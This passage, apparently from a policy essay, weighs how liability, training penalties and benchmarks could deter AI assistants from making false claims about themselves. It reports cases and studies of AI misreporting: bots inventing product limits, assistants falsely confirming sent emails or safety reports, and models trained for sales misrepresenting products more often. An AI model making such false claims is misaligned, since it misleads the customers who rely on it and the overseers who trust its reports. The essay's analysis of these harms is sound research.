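State laws can increase both p and L. Gillis and colleagues note that many states let consumers who win recover their lawyers' fees, along with multiple or minimum damages. If the email company had to pay three times its subscribers' losses, making the claim would become unprofitable once the chance of liability passed 28 percent. Recovering fees also makes small cases worth bringing. But five states bar consumers from recovering these fees, and two make consumers who lose pay the company's fees. Mississippi has restricted private suits so heavily that there are hardly any.

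A cheap first settlement can still deter a second offence, because once a company is under an FTC order, each violation can cost it up to $53,088. With a 10 percent chance of liability, 189 violations at that maximum would make the email company's $1 million claim unprofitable.

Many companies tell the truth even when lying would be profitable, because they value their reputations or because their employees object. The formula is most useful for predicting what the least scrupulous company will do.

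### The cost of preventing a false self-description

A false self-description may not benefit the company. Cursor's support bot invented a device limit, which drove customers away. A company has to decide whether preventing errors like that is worth the cost.

Suppose the email company could check every confirmation against the mail server for $200,000 a year, and this would prevent 10,000 false ones. The check would save money only if false confirmations cost the company more than $20 each on average. If one in 1,000 led to a payment, the average payment would have to exceed $20,000, which is implausible for a missed meeting. A regulator or a class action that dealt with all 10,000 could bring the total above $200,000 much more easily than individual customers could.

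### Making wrong answers costly in training

Developers face a similar problem when they train a model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that admits ignorance has none. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

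They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when the expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t > 0, which simplifies to c > t. The penalty therefore makes answering worthwhile only when c is above the chosen threshold t.

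For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 80 percent confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70 percent, the expected score is −0.2 points, so the model should say that it doesn't know.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined the rest. Accuracy alone favors the older model. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4. If each error lost 3 points, the scores would be −201 and −56, and even the newer model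 would have scored higher by declining every question. A heavy penalty improves a model's answers only if the model can distinguish those likely to be right from those likely to be wrong.

### Liability in place of the penalty

Expected liability, meaning the payment multiplied by its probability, could work like the lost points. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 cent to the email company, and one false answer in 1,000 leads to a $30 payment. Each false answer then costs 3 cents on average, so the company should want its assistant to answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. If only one false answer in 10,000 led to a payment, the threshold would fall to 23 percent, and the company would profit from letting the assistant bluff even when it was probably wrong.

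Customers also dislike refusals. If each "I don't know" cost the company 1 cent in goodwill, the 75 percent threshold would fall to 50 percent. So even with accurate enforcement, a company's model might guess more often than its users would want.

Legal liability differs from a training penalty in several ways. A training penalty follows every wrong answer immediately, but a lawsuit may come years later, after the company has replaced the model. The company pays, and the model changes only if the company adjusts its training. Kalai and colleagues also consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user.

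The most serious difference is probably that some harm goes unreported. Allan Brooks could not see whether OpenAI had received his report, and a subscriber may never learn why her client came at the wrong time. If a company penalized only the false statements that customers complained about, it could teach its model to avoid only the false claims that users can check. False statements such as "I've sent your email" would become rarer, but those such as "I've told our safety team" might remain as common as before.

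Testing solves much of this problem, because the company can know the truth in every test conversation. If its software has no way to send email, every "Done, I've sent it" is false, and the company can penalize all of them instead of only the one in 1,000 that might lead to a payment. The company would have to estimate its liability to decide how much testing is worthwhile, but would not have to wait for a lawsuit.

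A confidence threshold is still a poor substitute for checking whether a claim is true. In experiments by Barkan and colleagues, models consistently overestimated their chances of completing tasks. A model that is right half the time but estimates its chances at 90 percent would pass a 75 percent threshold and keep making false claims. When the claim is about a completed action, such as sending an email, checking the mail server is simpler than improving the model's estimate of whether it sent the message.

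### When training rewards only sales

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when training rewards persuasion and nothing penalizes false claims. They used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write competing sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products listed on Amazon. Twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between the pitches and explained their choices. El and Zou trained the models to imitate the winning pitches and, in a second version, also to predict the customers' comments.

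They then tested the models on 1,024 other products. GPT-4o compared each pitch with the product's description and flagged misrepresentations. The researchers instructed the models to be truthful. They ran everything with two simulated audiences, one described by short biographies and the other by demographic details such as age and income.

| Model and audience | Training | Gain in contests won, in percentage points | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
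|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | Winning pitches | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, biographies | Pitches and comments | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, biographies | Winning pitches | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, biographies | Pitches and comments | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, demographics | Winning pitches | 3.99 | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, demographics | Pitches and comments | 7.75 | 1.17% | 1.23% |
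| Llama, demographics | Winning pitches | 8.82 | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Llama, demographics | Pitches and comments | 7.09 | 2.44% | 3.58% |

A gain of 6 points means the trained model won 56 percent of its contests against the untrained one. Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons, but most of the increases were small. The researchers ran GPT-4o's check three times. For Llama's rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, two of the three runs found the same rate before and after training. The rise from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, about 12 more misleading pitches out of 1,024, is much better evidence because it appeared in all three runs.

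Larger increases in misrepresentation did not consistently accompany larger increases in sales. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by more than half in one comparison where it gained almost no sales, and hardly changed in the one where it gained the most. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training for sales can make a model less truthful, but not that the false statements produced the sales. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but the researchers did not test whether false details were the reason.

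In one example, the untrained model did not mention the material of a case for a Garmin watch, but a trained version called it "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description did not support. El and Zou argue that such statements could violate section 5. Under the substantiation rule, a seller with no other information about the material could be liable even if the case turned out to be silicone.

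The simulated customers could not handle the watch case, return it or complain, so only the instruction to be truthful discouraged false claims during training. Real buyers might punish some of these claims. The models were also small, and they described other companies' products rather than their own abilities. A more direct test of liability would repeat the experiment with a deduction for misrepresentation, varying its size and the share of false pitches that incur it. If the models still won more contests with a large deduction, the seller would have given up little by being honest.

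El and Zou found one restriction that a company had adopted itself. When they tried to train GPT-4o-mini to write election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales.

### How much leading models differ

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model answered wrongly, answered only in part, or declined to answer.

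Rates differ widely between leading models. In late October 2026, the rate was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, the firm reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Settings also matter. Carbon's rate fell to 4 percent when it used less reasoning.

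Companies can also change this behaviour quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92 to 51 percent with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 percentage points between two Google models. Both comparisons used an earlier version of the test, so these numbers cannot be compared with the October and November ones.

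This is good evidence that a company can make a model guess much less without making it less knowledgeable. Mark Walters lacked this kind of evidence about reasonable care. But OpenAI could answer that the test covers facts in subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and that a model that rarely invents legal facts might still invent a product feature.

A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, 8 percent. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score, 67, and answered 79 percent of the questions correctly. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 12 percent wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 percent it did not get right.

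The overall score deducts 1 point for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50 percent in Kalai's formula. Suppose a more cautious model answered 60 percent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 4 percent of the rest. It would score about 58, compared with Fable's 67. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the cautious model would score about 55 and Fable about 43. The size of the penalty can therefore determine which model looks best, and a company facing heavy liability might reasonably prefer a model that ranks lower today.

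Market pressure may explain some of the recent improvement. This test is one of nine in Artificial Analysis' main index, so wrong guesses lower a model's score in a ranking that customers read. Kalai and colleagues recommended this kind of change to the main rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's higher position partly to fewer hallucinations. The ranking also gives companies feedback much faster than a court could.

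### What companies have changed after legal action

No published study appears to have measured whether an AI company's models became more truthful after a lawsuit or an order. The cases are better evidence that companies change their wording. Apple removed "Available Now" from its web page, and DeepSeek agreed to a clearer warning in Italian. DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations but set no target.

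Researchers could study this fairly cheaply by asking a company's chatbot and several competitors' chatbots the same questions about their abilities before a court rules, and again some months after. If the company lost and its chatbot's false answers fell much more than its competitors' did, liability would be a plausible cause. The researchers would have to save the first set of answers at the time, because companies often withdraw old models. Spotlight PA's test of ten companion chatbots could be a starting point for studying false claims to hold a medical licence.

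### How liability could misfire

A warning is usually cheaper than a better model. Suppose the email company expects false confirmations to cost it $300,000 a year in liability, and the mail-server check costs $200,000, so the check is worth buying. If a notice that "this assistant can make mistakes" cut the expected liability by 80 percent, only $60,000 would remain, and the company would save money by printing the notice instead of buying the check. Courts and regulators can prevent this by giving a general warning little weight against a specific false statement about what the product has done.

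Companies may also make their advertising vaguer. Workado and Pieces got into trouble over precise figures, so a cautious competitor might replace "98 percent accurate" with "remarkably accurate". Hospitals and other professional buyers can refuse to buy without numbers, but ordinary consumers have less power to demand them. Vague wording can still get a company into trouble, as DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" slogan did.

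When a company stops publishing a figure, the public does not always lose much. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent, changed it to 2 percent when the announcement became widely visible, and then changed it back. OpenAI said it had made corrections to give its best estimates, and that most test results vary by a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's technical report gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitted even the number of questions.

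Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51 percent. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not contradict each other, but each would give a customer a very different idea of the product. A rule that made companies publish their definition and test method beside the number would be more useful than one that frightened them into removing it. Texas imposed part of this requirement on Pieces.

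Refusals are a bigger problem when the truth is uncertain. If the penalty for errors is high enough, a model scores best by declining every question, as the two OpenAI models would have at 3 points per error. But most questions about a product's features have a definite answer that the company knows. "I can draft this email, but you'll have to send it" is accurate and more helpful than "I can't discuss my abilities". A company can give its assistant a list of features so that the assistant doesn't have to guess.

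The company might still train its assistant to say little about itself. It would lose business if the assistant would not say whether it could send email, since customers need the answer to use the product. Customers are less likely to notice silence about an unflattering fact, such as how long the company keeps their conversations. Liability only for false statements would give the company more reason to keep the assistant silent on such subjects. The FTC can pursue some omissions as deceptive, but a specific duty to disclose important limits would be clearer.

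Liability might also discourage companies from publishing safety tests, a risk that the state lawsuits against OpenAI have already raised. Independent testing reduces this risk because firms such as Artificial Analysis can publish a model's results without the developer's agreement. But outsiders cannot easily measure everything. For example, only the company can count how often its assistant falsely told customers that it had sent an email.

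### Choosing between the available rules

Limiting liability to marketing claims would be the simplest approach. Regulators and competitors can see advertisements, which makes the chance of liability relatively high, and nobody has to argue about whether the claims are the company's own. But a company could then advertise cautiously and let its assistant make the false promises in private. Treating a company's failure to disclose a known fault to customers as deception would close part of this gap.

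A duty of truthfulness would go much further. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. New institutions would evaluate systems before and after release. This standard does not depend on whether a model intends to deceive, and it would excuse errors that no current system could recognize. Evans and colleagues also warn that political interests could capture these institutions, and critics of the FTC's 2026 proposal have a similar concern.

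Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident answers that contain subtle errors, could gradually degrade shared knowledge even if no single error does much harm. They find that existing European law imposes only limited duties of truth, confined to particular sectors, and want providers to have a broader one. Such a duty could reach harms that nobody reports, which ordinary lawsuits miss. But someone would have to decide what counts as true on contested subjects.

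A duty covering only an assistant's statements about its own features and actions would avoid most of that difficulty, because the company has records showing whether its product can send email and whether it sent a particular message.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would be wary of any special rule. He argues that general law, developed case by case, can handle new technology, and that rules written for one technology tend to protect established companies and lock in early designs. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes. Section 5 partly supports his view, since its definition of deception already fits a false confirmation. But even a well-drafted general law deters little if harm goes unreported. Legislators could address that without changing what counts as deceptive, for example by requiring companies to keep records of false self-descriptions that customers report.

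A safe harbour would protect companies that test their assistants' claims. The email company might qualify if it gave its assistant an accurate list of features, tested the assistant's claims before each release, kept the results and promptly corrected any false claim that users reported. This would answer the complaint that no company can prevent every error, and would give companies a reason to test and keep records instead of avoiding evidence that could later be used against them.

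If the law protected any company whose false confirmation rate was below 1 percent, a product that confirmed 10,000 emails a day could produce almost 100 false confirmations daily without consequence, and the company would have no legal incentive to improve further. It would be better to protect the company from penalties but still require it to compensate customers for their losses. The protection should also end if the company knows about a recurring false claim and fails to fix it. Dickinson's concern about established companies also applies, because a large company can afford extensive tests more easily than a start-up. Scaling the required tests to the number of users and the seriousness of the possible harm would help.

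Developers have also written their own honesty rules. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already said that expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes honesty and transparency one of five values. A company can revise such a document much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and can apply it to harms too small for a lawsuit.

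The weakness of these rules is that the developer decides whether it has followed them. Consumer protection law could supply some outside enforcement. If a company told customers that it trained its assistant to admit uncertainty, but its internal records showed that it rewarded confident guesses, a regulator could challenge the published rule as a false marketing claim. A general commitment to honesty would be much harder to test than a specific promise, such as that the assistant will never report an action that the software has not recorded.
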